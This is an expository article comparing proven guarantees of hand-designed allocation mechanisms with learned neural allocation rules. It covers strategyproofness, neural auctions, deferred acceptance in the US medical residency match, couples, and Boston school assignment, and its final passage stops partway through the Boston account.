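# Provable guarantees of hand-designed mechanisms versus learned allocation policies

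## What a proven guarantee is and what a learned allocation rule is

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to set rules for people whose preferences are private. Examples include auctions, voting systems and the procedures cities use to assign children to schools. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the subject from Leonid Hurwicz's papers of 1960 to 1973. For most of its history, researchers wrote the rules by hand and then tried to prove how those rules would behave. Since 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks, which are functions with thousands of adjustable numbers, to make allocations, and they judge the results mainly by testing.

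A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports, such as ranked lists or bids, into an allocation, with or without payments. The designer cannot see participants' true preferences, and a report that differs from a participant's true preference is a misreport. The designer's objective is a measure of how good an allocation is, such as the participants' total welfare or a seller's revenue. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) set up the problem this way in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*.

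### Three tenants and three flats

Suppose a housing office has a garden flat, a corner flat and an attic for three tenants, whose true preferences are these:

| Tenant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | garden | attic | corner |
| Ben | garden | corner | attic |
| Chloe | corner | garden | attic |

The office asks for ranked lists and picks the allocation with the smallest total of ranks, counting 1 for a first choice, 2 for a second and 3 for a third. Ties go to whoever comes earlier in the alphabet. If everyone tells the truth, Ana gets the attic, Ben the garden flat and Chloe the corner flat, for a total of 4. Every other allocation totals 5 or more.

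Ana can do better by swapping the attic and the corner flat on her list. Putting her in the attic then adds 3 to the total instead of 2, so two allocations tie at 5, and the tie-break gives her the garden flat. Ben gets his last choice instead of his first. He can respond by listing the corner flat first, which gets it for him and sends Chloe to the attic. None of the three can then gain by changing their list again, and the total, measured by their true preferences, has gone from 4 to 6.

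Under serial dictatorship, a cruder rule, Ana takes the flat she likes best, Ben chooses from what is left, and Chloe chooses after him. This also gives a total of 6, but no tenant can gain from a false list. A tenant's list has no effect on which flats remain when her turn comes, and the rule gives her whichever of those she ranked highest. This argument is a proof for any number of tenants and flats.

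The office's first rule looks two points better on paper but, in this instance, is no better once the tenants have learned to use it. Alignment here means that the allocation serves the people it affects and continues to do so once they react to the rule. Serial dictatorship still works when people react to it, though Chloe, who gets the attic, might not think it serves her. Conitzer and Sandholm expected software to make such reactions more of a problem, because an expert can write a misreporting strategy once and copies of the program can then use it for many unsophisticated people. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, state the same aim for AI agents that deal with one another, which is to design incentives that lead to behaviour that is good for society.

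### What strategyproofness requires

Serial dictatorship is strategyproof: no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Auction papers call the same property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Write $f$ for the mechanism, $\theta_i$ for participant $i$'s true preference, $\theta_i'$ for anything she might report instead, $\theta_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else, and $u_i$ for how much she values an outcome. Then strategyproofness is the condition

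$$u_i(\theta_i, f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})) \ge u_i(\theta_i, f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}))$$

for every participant, every true preference, every misreport and every set of others' reports. The last "every" does much of the work. There is a weaker condition, Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility, under which honesty has to pay only on average and only if the others are honest too. Strategyproofness needs no such assumption, and as Conitzer and Sandholm point out, it gives people reason to tell the truth even when the others behave irrationally.

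In principle, a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that reward honesty. If people game a mechanism, the designer can add a layer that asks for their true preferences and then games the mechanism for them. The outcome is the same as before, and nobody gains by lying to the layer. Economists call this the revelation principle.

With three tenants, a computer can check the condition by brute force. Each tenant has 6 possible true lists, 5 false alternatives to each, and 36 possible combinations of the others' lists, which makes 3,240 comparisons for the three tenants together. With ten tenants and ten flats, there are about $4 \times 10^{65}$ combinations of lists, too many for any computer to check. If bids can take any value, the number is infinite. The remaining options are to prove the condition for every case at once or to test it on a sample.

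### From automated design to neural networks

In 1981, Roger Myerson found the auction that maximizes expected revenue from the sale of a single item. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, by You, Zhuang and colleagues, reported in January 2026 that the exact optimum was still unknown for as few as two bidders and two items.

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer designs a mechanism for each case instead of people looking for general solutions. The designer supplies the participants, a list of the preferences each might have, the probability of each preference and an objective. The computer then searches for the non-manipulable mechanism that scores best on that objective. One attraction was that this could get around impossibility results. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, for instance, when there are at least three possible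 outcomes, any rule that does not follow one dictator gives somebody a reason to lie under some preferences. If those preferences cannot arise in the case at hand, nobody has a reason to lie and the rule can still be used.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best mechanism without lotteries is NP-complete even for two participants, so no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. If lotteries are allowed, linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the best mechanism. Both versions require the mechanism to satisfy an honesty constraint, so this first kind of automated design kept the guarantee, at least for the preferences on the designer's list.

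But the linear program grows exponentially with the number of participants and items. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, ran one for two bidders and three items, with each bidder's value for an item limited to five levels. It had about 4 million constraints and took 69 hours. When they rounded values between those levels to apply the result, bidders could gain by lying and sometimes paid more than the goods were worth to them.

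Their alternative, first posted in 2017, was RegretNet, a pair of neural networks that take in the bids. One outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the other outputs the payments. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks to raise revenue on sampled bids, and applies a penalty whenever a search finds a bidder who could have gained by lying. RegretNet is a learned allocation rule, meaning that the parameters of the rule, or of the score it depends on, are fitted to data or simulations. It took about nine hours on the two-bidder, three-item auction, and bidders could gain less by lying than under the linear program.

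Later work has widened the search. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) has language models write the mechanism as program code so that people can read it. Thoma and colleagues train one network to produce rules for a whole class of games with two to sixteen actions per player.

### What tests of a learned rule establish

Dütting and colleagues trained RegretNet on 640,000 sampled sets of valuations and tested it on another 10,000. For each bidder in each test case, they looked for the most profitable lie by starting from 1,000 random bids and improving each one step by step. They then averaged the gains. In eight auctions of two items, the average gain was below 0.001.

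That is a good result, but it is a much weaker claim than strategyproofness. An average gain of 0.001 could mean no gain in 99 cases out of 100 and a gain of 0.1 in the hundredth, and the bidder in that case may well know that she can gain. A participant's regret is the most she could gain by misreporting, and a search only estimates it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that this estimate can never exceed the true regret. In some neural auctions, You and colleagues found that the true regret was several hundred times the published estimate.

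Dütting and colleagues proved that, with high probability, if their method achieves low average regret on the training sample, it will also do so on fresh valuations from the same distribution. This guarantee covers only average regret. It also assumes that the search found the most profitable lie in each sampled case, and it no longer holds if bidders start to value things differently.

### Two distinctions, four combinations

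Whether a rule is hand-designed or learned is a separate question from what anyone has proved about it. Both kinds of rules exist with and without proven guarantees.

| | Proven for every input | Measured on a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Deferred acceptance | The residency algorithm with couples |
| Learned | A neural auction built from a fixed menu | A neural auction trained with a penalty |

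In deferred acceptance, one side of a market proposes, and each participant on the other side holds the best offer received so far until no proposals remain. The resulting matching is always stable, meaning that no two participants would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The procedure is strategyproof only for the proposing side. *Strategy-Proof Approximation Algorithms for the Stable Marriage Problem* (2019) explains this limit by citing Alvin Roth's theorem that no mechanism that always gives stable matchings is strategyproof for everyone.

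The algorithm that places new American doctors in hospital posts descends from deferred acceptance but no longer has its guarantees. Couples want two posts near each other, so a hospital may turn an applicant away to hold a place for someone who later withdraws because her husband lost his post. When couples take part, a stable matching may not exist. Roth and Peranson, who designed the current version, wrote of the existing theory in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999) that "none of the theorems applies directly". They ran candidate versions on the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1993, 1994 and 1995. No run failed, and changing the order in which the new algorithm processed people altered the result for at most 12 of 22,937 applicants.

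Dütting and colleagues offer the same kind of evidence for a neural network, performance on a sample of cases, but here the cases were real. *Couples can be tractable* (2023) reports that the doctors' match has produced a stable matching every year since couples first took part in 1983, with small adjustments to hospitals' capacities where necessary, even though the general problem is NP-hard. The 2026 match involved 1,258 couples and 44,344 positions, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026). A future set of lists could still have no stable matching, but after four decades few people would call the algorithm unreliable.

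RegretNet is a learned rule whose guarantee rests on measurement, but some learned rules have a proven guarantee. One is RochetNet, which sells to a single buyer from a menu of bundles and prices. Training sets the menu, and the rule gives the buyer the entry that is best for her according to her report. Since her report cannot change the menu, lying cannot get her a better entry. This holds whatever numbers training produces, so a badly trained menu loses the seller revenue but gives the buyer no reason to lie. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the drawback is a restricted class of mechanisms, which means the network cannot represent every auction a designer might want.

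A learned rule can also lead to a proven one. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) starts from a neural network's output on small cases, generalises the pattern to any number of items, and proves the resulting mechanism optimal by ordinary mathematics. It is also possible to prove properties of a trained network directly, but Kong and colleagues report that such verification is hard to scale.

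### What a guarantee rests on

A guarantee is a property proved for every input that the stated model allows. Its practical value depends on the proof, the model of the participants, the code that runs, and the choice of property.

Published proofs sometimes contain errors. The revised version of *Monotone comparative statics under dual submodularity* (2023), which studies a form of deferred acceptance for whole populations, includes a "corrected" result about equilibrium. Its formal results now have counterparts in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. This removes most of the doubt about the steps, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the paper's readers take it to mean. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of economics proofs that AI systems helped to write in Lean, lists one auction paper at 14,624 lines and human review of its translation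 at 0 of 30.

The model of participants is usually the weaker point. Many auction theorems assume that bidders have quasilinear utility, which Conitzer and Sandholm explain means that each bidder is neutral towards risk, does not care what happens to friends or enemies, and values money independently of everything else about the outcome. They call this assumption "quite unrealistic". Strategyproofness concerns one person who lies alone, so it does not protect against two bidders who agree on their bids beforehand. The theorems about the doctors' match stopped applying when applicants included married couples, although the proofs were correct.

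A theorem about an algorithm also does not automatically apply to the software that implements it. Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions, handles more than a million candidates a year. One of its algorithms moves holders of need-based scholarships up each course's ranking until they make up a required share. In *Vérification de l'algorithme de calcul des ordres d'appel dans Parcoursup*, Castéran, Gimbert and colleagues (2022) formally verified this algorithm, using a computer-checked proof that it has the required properties for all inputs. The work came to about 8,000 lines in the language WhyML. The platform runs a Java program, which they could not verify directly and had to translate almost line by line.

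For the Java program, the platform relies on checks during each run and on a comparison with a second, independent implementation. Castéran and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can certify only completed runs, not future ones, but note that they apply to the program candidates use and were ready in the first year, long before the proofs. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) has the same gap between what is proven and what is run, since Lean checks the specification of a variant of deferred acceptance while separate Python programs compute the results.

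Finally, someone has to choose which property to prove. Strategyproofness alone is not enough, since a housing office that ignored every applicant's list and assigned flats by surname would be strategyproof. Roth's theorem shows that no matching mechanism can guarantee stability and also make honesty the best strategy for both sides of a market. Parcoursup's specification requires that, at every point in the order of offers, scholarship holders make up at least the required share for as long as any remain. Where that is the only quota, the algorithm must also change the course's own ranking as little as possible. Castéran and colleagues give an example with eleven candidates and a required share of 20 per cent, in which the scholarship holder ranked third moves up to first and the one ranked tenth moves up to sixth. The proof establishes that the algorithm always meets this specification,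 but whoever sets the rate must decide whether the share should be 20 per cent.

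## Deferred acceptance in the match of doctors to hospitals

New doctors in the United States start work in a training job called a residency. The National Resident Matching Program, the clearinghouse that fills most of these jobs, has used some form of deferred acceptance since the early 1950s. The first proofs of what the procedure does appeared about a decade later, in Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962).

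### The procedure on a small market

Take three workers and three firms with one job each, and suppose that everyone would rather have any partner than none.

| Worker | Ranking of firms | Firm | Ranking of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2, f3, f1 | f1 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | w2, w3, w1 |
| w3 | f1, f3, f2 | f3 | w3, w1, w2 |

When the workers propose, the procedure runs as follows:

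1. Each worker applies to the first firm on her list.
2. Each firm holds the best acceptable application it has and rejects the others.
3. Each worker who has just received a rejection applies to the next firm on her list. Firms compare the new applications with the one they hold, keep the best and reject the rest.
4. Step 3 repeats until there are no new applications. Each firm then hires the worker whose application it holds.

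In the first round, w1 and w2 apply to f2, and w3 applies to f1. Because f2 prefers w2, it rejects w1. In the second round, w1 applies to f3, which has no other applicant and holds her. No one is rejected in this round, so the procedure stops with w1 at f3, w2 at f2 and w3 at f1. Workers w2 and w3 get their first choice, w1 gets her second, and f1 gets its last.

If the firms propose instead, each makes an offer to a different worker and the procedure stops after one round, with w1 at f1, w2 at f2 and w3 at f3. Every firm gets its first choice, while w1 gets her last and w3 her second.

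Both matchings are stable because neither has a blocking pair, meaning a worker and a firm who prefer each other to their assigned partners. No other matching is stable, because w2 and f2 are each other's first choice and would block any matching that separated them.

### Proofs that it ends, is stable and favours the proposers

The procedure ends because no worker applies to the same firm twice. With $n$ workers and $n$ firms, Gale and Shapley showed that it takes at most $n^2 - 2n + 2$ rounds, which is 5 for this market.

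To see that the result is stable, suppose a worker prefers some firm to the one she ends up with. She must have applied to that firm earlier and been rejected, either because the firm found her unacceptable or because it held an application from someone it preferred. The firm only ever replaced the application it held with a better one, so it still does not want her, and the two are not a blocking pair.

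The result is also the best stable matching for every worker. Call a firm achievable for a worker if they are partners in at least one stable matching. Suppose a worker is rejected by a firm achievable for her, and consider the first such rejection, in which firm $f$ rejects worker $w$ and holds $w'$ instead. Every firm that $w'$ ranks above $f$ has already rejected her, and no worker had yet been rejected by a firm achievable for her, so $w'$ likes $f$ at least as much as any firm she can achieve. Now take a stable matching in which $w$ works at $f$. In that matching, $w'$ has no job or a firm she likes less than $f$, and $f$ prefers her to $w$. The pair $f$ and $w'$ would therefore block the matching, which contradicts its stability. So no worker is ever rejected by a firm achievable for her, and each worker ends up with the best firm she can achieve.

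The same matching is the worst stable one for the firms. Suppose the procedure gives $f$ the worker $w$, and another stable matching gives $f$ someone it likes less. Since $f$ is the best achievable firm for $w$, she must have a firm she likes less in that other matching. Then $w$ and $f$ would block it, so it could not be stable. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, everyone on the proposing side gets their first choice and everyone on the other side gets their last.

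This conflict of interest implies that the same workers have jobs in every stable matching, as McVitie and Wilson proved in 1970. Every worker who has a job in a given stable matching also has one in the workers' best stable matching, because she does at least as well there, so the workers' best matching fills at least as many jobs. Every firm that fills its job in the workers' best matching also fills it in the given matching, because firms do at least as well there, so the given matching fills at least as many jobs. The two matchings therefore fill the same number of jobs, and the same workers and firms must be matched in both.

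### Why proposers cannot gain by lying

Under deferred acceptance, a worker gains nothing by applying to a realistic job before her dream job. Many people's instinct is to do so, in case the realistic jobs are gone by the time the dream job turns them down. But no firm commits until the end, so a worker who reaches her third choice late has the same chance there as if she had applied to it first.

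Dubins and Freedman in 1981 and Roth in 1982 proved that the proposing side can never gain by misreporting its preferences. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, calls the original proofs difficult and notes that easier ones follow from a stronger theorem from 1987. There is also a short proof based on the fact that the same workers have jobs in every stable matching.

Suppose a worker $w$ could get firm $f$ with a false list, and that she truly prefers $f$ to what honesty gives her.

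We first replace the false list with one that names only $f$. The matching that gave her $f$ is still stable, since she has the only firm she now lists and nobody else's list has changed. She therefore has a job in every matching that is stable for these lists.

Now suppose she submits her true list, cut off just below $f$. If the procedure left her without a job, the resulting matching would also be stable for the lists in which she names only $f$, because removing firms from her list cannot create a blocking pair. But she has a job in every matching that is stable for those lists. So the shortened true list gets her $f$ or something better.

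Finally, suppose she submits her full true list. The procedure uses the entries below $f$ only if $f$ rejects her, which does not happen. She therefore gets $f$ or better, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof covers one worker lying alone. The 1987 theorem by Demange, Gale and Sotomayor adds that no group of workers can all gain by lying together. But Roth gives an example in which a proposer who will get his last choice regardless can stop competing for his other choices. Two rivals then get their first choices, and he loses nothing. If they can pay him even a small sum, all three gain.

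### Why no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides

When the workers propose, firm f1 in the small market can gain by falsely declaring w3 unacceptable. In the first round, f1 rejects w3 and f2 rejects w1, and both workers then apply to f3. Firm f3 keeps w3 and rejects w1, who applies to f1. The procedure ends with f1 matched to w1, its first choice, instead of w3, its last. Reordering its list would not have worked, because f1 would still have held w3, its only applicant.

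A different stable procedure would not solve the problem, and two workers and two firms are enough to prove it. Remove w2 and f2 from the example:

| Worker | Ranking of firms | Firm | Ranking of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f3, f1 | f1 | w1, w3 |
| w3 | f1, f3 | f3 | w3, w1 |

There are two stable matchings, one in which both workers get their first choice and one in which both firms do. A stable mechanism must pick one of them. If it picks the workers' favourite, f1 can declare w3 unacceptable. The firms' favourite is then the only stable matching, so the mechanism must pick it, and f1 gains. If the mechanism picks the firms' favourite, w1 can gain in the same way by declaring f1 unacceptable. The argument assumes only that the mechanism is stable, so it also applies to a trained neural network. Networks for two-sided matching can therefore only compromise between stability and strategy-proofness.

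Hospitals with several posts have further ways to gain by misreporting. Suppose hospital H has two posts and ranks doctors a, b, c, while hospital K has one post and ranks them b, a, c. Doctor a prefers K, while b and c prefer H. The only stable matching gives b and c to H, and a to K. If H leaves b off its list, b goes to K, and H gets a and c, which it prefers. H gains this way whichever side proposes. Roth proved in 1985 that no stable mechanism makes honesty the best strategy for all hospitals, and Sönmez proved in 1997 that under any stable mechanism a hospital can sometimes gain by misreporting its number of posts. Honesty remains the best strategy for the doctors when they propose.

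### How the American match came to use it

Between 1900 and 1945, hospitals competed for medical students by making offers earlier and earlier, until students were accepting jobs almost two years before graduation. Economists call this drift unravelling. Hospitals had few grades to go on that early, and students had seen little clinical medicine. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold student records until a fixed date, which stopped the drift but crowded the offers into a short period. Students held one offer while hoping for a better one. Hospitals whose offers were refused found that their next choices had already accepted jobs elsewhere, so hospitals began to demand immediate answers.

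The medical associations therefore set up a clearinghouse. The algorithm they first proposed was unstable and made it risky for students to list their true preferences. They replaced it at the last minute with one adapted from a regional scheme in Boston. In 1984 Roth showed that this algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing.

For a time, even specialists did not know that the clearinghouse used deferred acceptance. In 1972 Elliott Peranson, who was designing a similar match for medical school admissions, believed from the published literature that the clearinghouse still used the flawed algorithm, and he worked out deferred acceptance himself. When he visited its office and asked the staff to solve some examples, their answers showed that the clearinghouse already used it. Peranson told Roth that he was not sure anyone knew what the clearinghouse's computer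 programs actually did.

The question of who proposes became public in the mid-1990s, when student groups and Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen argued that the match favoured hospitals and that students might do better by gaming it. They had a point in theory, because the hospital-proposing version gives applicants their worst stable matching. In 1995 the clearinghouse commissioned Roth to direct a redesign, and the first match with a new, applicant-proposing algorithm took place in March 1998.

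### Whether stability keeps a clearinghouse alive

The argument that a clearinghouse needs stability is practical and does not follow from the mathematical proofs. A hospital and a doctor who prefer each other to their assigned partners can find this out with a phone call or two and make their own arrangement. If enough of them expect to do so, the market goes back to early offers.

By the late 1960s, British medical students were accepting jobs a year and a half before graduation, and a royal commission recommended clearinghouses like the American one. The American literature did not describe the algorithm in detail, so each region devised its own. In *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, Roth (1996) used seven of these regional markets to test whether stability explained the American clearinghouse's success.

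Newcastle's scheme multiplied the rank a student gave a hospital by the rank the hospital gave the student, and filled posts in order of the product, smallest first. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) explains how this encouraged students and hospitals to arrange matches in advance. If a student and a hospital rank each other fourth, their product is 16, so the hospital may first have to take its fifteenth choice, who ranked it first and has a product of 15. A student and a hospital that agree beforehand to rank each other first have a product of 1 and avoid this risk. Kagel and Roth, in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, report that although participation was compulsory, 80 per cent of the preferences submitted by students and hospitals when Newcastle abandoned the scheme in 1981 named only a mutual first choice, because they had arranged the matches in advance.

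Roth's 2002 paper lists clearinghouses in Britain and North America for doctors, dentists, pharmacists, lawyers and sororities. All nine entries with stable mechanisms were still in use, although lawyers in British Columbia had left theirs. Of the seven with unstable mechanisms, five had failed. The other two, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, were the smallest markets, and each placed the graduates of one medical school in its associated teaching hospitals. Kagel and Roth note that the dental specialty of periodontics also left a stable match, in 1997.

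These markets differed in more than their algorithms, so Kagel and Roth ran an experiment that varied only the algorithm. Each market had twelve people, six playing firms and six playing workers. Half of each group were "high productivity" partners, worth about \$15 to whoever matched with them, and the other half were worth about \$5. Each firm could make one offer in each of three periods. Matching cost each partner \$2 in the first period, \$1 in the second, and nothing in the third. After ten rounds, Kagel and Roth added a clearinghouse for anyone still unmatched in the third period. It used either Newcastle's algorithm or the stable one from Edinburgh.

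Before the clearinghouse opened, participants were losing about \$8 per market to early matches, out of a possible \$24. In the first five rounds afterwards, the choice of algorithm made no difference. By the last five of the fifteen rounds, early matching had declined under the stable algorithm but not under Newcastle's. A later experiment by Ünver found that the type of algorithm used at Cambridge and the London Hospital did no better than Newcastle's under equal conditions, which suggests that those two schemes survived because of their unusual markets.

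Kagel and Roth's experiment, in which twelve people played for a few dollars, was very different from a national labour market, and they chose payoffs that made a bad match much more costly than an early one. But the experiment agrees with the field record and rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the regions with stable schemes were easier markets to organise. The exceptions show that stability is neither necessary for a scheme to survive nor always sufficient.

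### The rural hospitals theorem

Rural hospitals in the United States often cannot fill their residency posts, and a disproportionate number of the doctors they do hire trained at foreign medical schools. During the redesign, people asked whether a new algorithm could help these hospitals, but Roth had proved in 1986 that no algorithm that produces stable matches could.

The rural hospitals theorem extends the result about workers and jobs to hospitals with many posts. It assumes that rankings are strict and that a hospital's preference between two doctors does not depend on whom else it hires. Under those conditions, the same doctors find jobs and each hospital fills the same number of posts in every stable matching. A hospital that has an empty post in one stable matching also gets the same doctors in all of them, so changing which side proposes does not change which doctors an understaffed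 hospital gets.

The theorem is useful to whoever runs the match because their choice of stable procedure doesn't affect who gets a job. It also limits what a health ministry can do. To get more doctors into rural posts, a government has to change the preferences or the posts, for instance with higher pay or fewer places in cities, or accept a matching that some doctors and hospitals would want to undo. The theorem doesn't determine whether the extra care would be worth that instability.

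The guarantee also does not cover pay, because hospitals set it before the match. In 2002, three former residents filed an antitrust suit alleging that the match was a conspiracy to hold down wages. Niederle and Roth found that medical specialties with and without a centralised match paid about the same. In 2004, Congress passed a law confirming that running such a match does not violate the antitrust laws.

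### Where couples break the proofs

Gale and Shapley already knew that some matching problems have no stable matching. If four students share two double rooms, three of them may each be the first choice of another of the three, while all three rank the fourth last. Whoever shares with the fourth student can then always find someone willing to swap. The proof that a stable matching exists requires two separate sides and applicants who each want a single job.

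When the clearinghouse began, almost all medical students were men, but by the 1970s many graduates were married to each other. Before 1983, a couple had to name a "leading member", whom the algorithm placed first. It then removed distant posts from the other partner's list and looked for a nearby one. Many couples rejected the results and made their own arrangements with hospitals. Roth attributes this to an "iron law of marriage", that "you can't be happier than your spouse". Couples care about which pair of jobs they get, but the algorithm treated each partner's list separately.

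The clearinghouse later allowed couples to rank pairs of jobs, which brought them back but removed the guarantee that a stable matching exists. Roth's 2007 survey includes a small example by Klaus and Klijn with no stable matching. A couple, s1 and s2, will accept only s1 at hospital h1 and s2 at hospital h2. A single doctor, s3, prefers h1 to h2. Each hospital has one post, and h1 prefers s1 to s3, while h2 prefers s3 to s2.

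- If the couple get their two jobs, s3 has none. Hospital h2 would rather have s3 than s2, so those two block the matching.
- If the couple have no jobs and s3 is at h1, then h1 would rather have s1, and h2 has an empty post that it would give to s2. The couple and the two hospitals block.
- If the couple have no jobs and s3 is at h2 or unemployed, then h1 is empty and s3 would rather be there. Those two block.

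Every possible matching falls under one of these cases, so none is stable. The other theorems also fail, because even when stable matchings exist, there may be no best one for applicants, and different people may get jobs in different stable matchings.

The algorithm that Roth and Peranson built adds applicants to the market one at a time. Each newcomer applies down her preference list, and anyone she displaces applies down his. If a hospital displaces one member of a couple, the algorithm withdraws the other from their job. It records the hospital that loses this second doctor, and later lets applicants who might form a blocking pair with that hospital apply again from the top of their lists. Without couples or other complications, the algorithm reduces to ordinary deferred acceptance with applicants proposing.

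The withdrawals can make the process loop, so the designers had to run experiments to decide the order in which to add people. On the 1994 lists, one version of the algorithm went into 59 loops when it processed couples first and none when it processed them last, so Roth and Peranson chose to process couples after single applicants.

### Counting who could gain

The strategyproofness theorem also fails when a match includes couples, so Roth and Peranson estimated how many people in five actual matches could have gained by misreporting. They could not test every false list for about 20,000 applicants, so they tested truncations, in which an applicant cuts her list off just above the job she would otherwise get. For example, someone who got her third choice would list only her first two.

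They cut every applicant's list in this way at once and ran the match again. Many applicants lost their jobs and some got better ones. They then restored the lists of everyone who had not improved and repeated the process until the group with cut lists stopped shrinking. For the 1995 lists and the new algorithm, the first pass cut 18,170 lists, and 5,758 of those applicants did better. By the end, two applicants remained in the group. They did the same for residency programmes, the hospital departments that hire. "Old" in the table is the mainly hospital-proposing algorithm used until 1997.

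| Year | Applicants | Applicants who could gain, old | Applicants who could gain, new | Programmes that could gain, old | Programmes that could gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

The figures are upper limits on gains from truncation, because some of those counted may have gained only because others shortened their lists. When Roth and Peranson retested half of the 1995 programmes, their estimate for the new algorithm fell from 36 to 22, out of more than 3,700. In a separate test, at most 32 programmes in any year could have improved their remaining matches under the new algorithm by hiding posts.

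As the theory of simple markets predicts, the switch to applicant proposals gave applicants fewer opportunities to gain by misreporting their preferences and gave programmes more. Only 14 to 21 applicants a year, about one in a thousand, would have had a different outcome under the other algorithm. In three of the five years, some of them would have preferred their outcome under the old algorithm, which cannot happen in a market without couples or other linked positions. The students who campaigned for the change were right that it would tend to favour applicants.

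The counts are not a guarantee. In a simple market, testing truncations is enough, because any applicant who can gain from a false list can gain as much from a truncated one. That theorem does not cover couples, so a different false list might have worked where truncation failed. Roth and Peranson checked indirectly how far the real match departs from the theory by deleting everything applicants and hospitals had ranked below their match, which would change nothing in a simple market. When they did this to the lists of more than 60,000 applicants, only four applicants' results changed.

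More importantly, an individual applicant lacks the information she needs to truncate her list successfully. She would have to know the highest-ranked program she could get, and if she cuts one entry too many, she may have no job.

### Why the numbers are small

These counts are based on the lists people submitted. If participants had already gamed the match as well as they could, few opportunities would be left to find. Roth and Peranson addressed this problem by simulating markets in which they knew the true preferences.

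They gave each simulated applicant random preferences and measured the share who would get a different job depending on which side proposed. When every applicant ranked every job, the share rose with the size of the market and passed 90 per cent at 1,000 applicants. When each applicant ranked only 15 jobs, in a market of more than 10,000, the share was below 0.1 per cent. Real applicants attend a limited number of interviews, and most list no more than 15 programmes. The simulations had no couples, but the results were the same size as those in the real match, so misreported preferences are unlikely to explain the low counts there.

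In 2005 Immorlica and Mahdian proved that in one-to-one markets with random preferences and short lists, the share of people with more than one possible stable partner becomes small as the market grows. In 2007 Kojima and Pathak extended this to employers with several posts, proving that when workers propose, the share of employers that could gain from any combination of false rankings and hidden posts goes to zero as the market grows.

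These theorems cover every possible misreport, which the computer experiments could not, but they depend on assumptions about the market. Kojima and Pathak assume that every employer finds every applicant acceptable and that applicants draw their short lists independently from the same distribution, but future surgeons and future psychiatrists do not draw from the same one. The result also concerns the proportion of employers that can gain by misreporting as the market grows toward infinite size, so a particular hospital may still be able to gain in a given year.

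Neither theorem covers couples. In 2007 Roth conjectured that the chance of having no stable matching also goes to zero in large markets if couples make up a limited or shrinking share of applicants. Kojima, Pathak and Roth proved a result of this kind in 2013, for markets with relatively few couples and short lists. Roth had based the conjecture on experience. By 2007, more than three dozen labour markets had adopted the Roth–Peranson design, and as far as he knew, their matches had failed to find a stable matching fewer than half a dozen times in ten years.

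## Boston's school assignment, and whether participants tell the truth

In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to assign children to public schools by deferred acceptance, replacing a rule the city had used since 1999. The theory behind the doctors' match applies here, but the problem is simpler because Boston's schools have no say in whom they admit. The district ranks the applicants to each school, mostly by whether they have a sibling there, whether they live within walking distance, and a lottery number. Schools therefore have no preferences to misreport, and when students do the proposing, everyone who submits a list does best by ranking schools honestly.

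A blocking pair in this setting is a student and a school she prefers to her assigned one, where the school has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Economists say such a student has justified envy.

### The old rule and its replacement

Economists call the old rule the Boston mechanism. It filled seats in rounds:

1. Each school considered only the students who listed it first, and admitted them in order of priority until it ran out of seats or students.
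2. Each school with seats left did the same with the remaining students who listed it second.
3. The rounds continued down the lists until every student had a place or had no choices left.

Boston made admissions final in every round, whereas deferred acceptance keeps them provisional until the end. An example with three students and three schools, each with one seat, is enough to show why this matters.

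| Student | Ranking of schools | School | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Park, River, Hill | Park | Eli, Fay, Dana |
| Eli | River, Park, Hill | River | Dana, Eli, Fay |
| Fay | Park, River, Hill | Hill | Dana, Eli, Fay |

If all three are honest under the old rule, Fay beats Dana to Park, and Eli gets River. Dana has the highest priority at River, but by the second round Eli already has the only seat, so Dana ends up at Hill, her last choice.

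If Dana lists River first instead, her priority there counts and she gets the seat. Fay still gets Park. Eli has the highest priority at Park but applies a round too late, so he goes to Hill. By submitting a false list, Dana gets her second choice instead of her last and leaves Eli worse off.

Under deferred acceptance, all three can submit honest lists. Park holds Fay and rejects Dana, who applies to River. River rejects Eli to make room for her, and Eli applies to Park, which rejects Fay to make room for him. River also rejects Fay, so she goes to Hill. Eli gets Park, and Dana gets River with an honest list, whereas before she needed a false one.

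### Why Boston changed its rule

Boston's own school guide advised parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools", yet officials doubted that many families submitted false lists. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall asking the officials at a first meeting in 2003 which elementary school was the most popular. The officials named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because families could not get in without priority.

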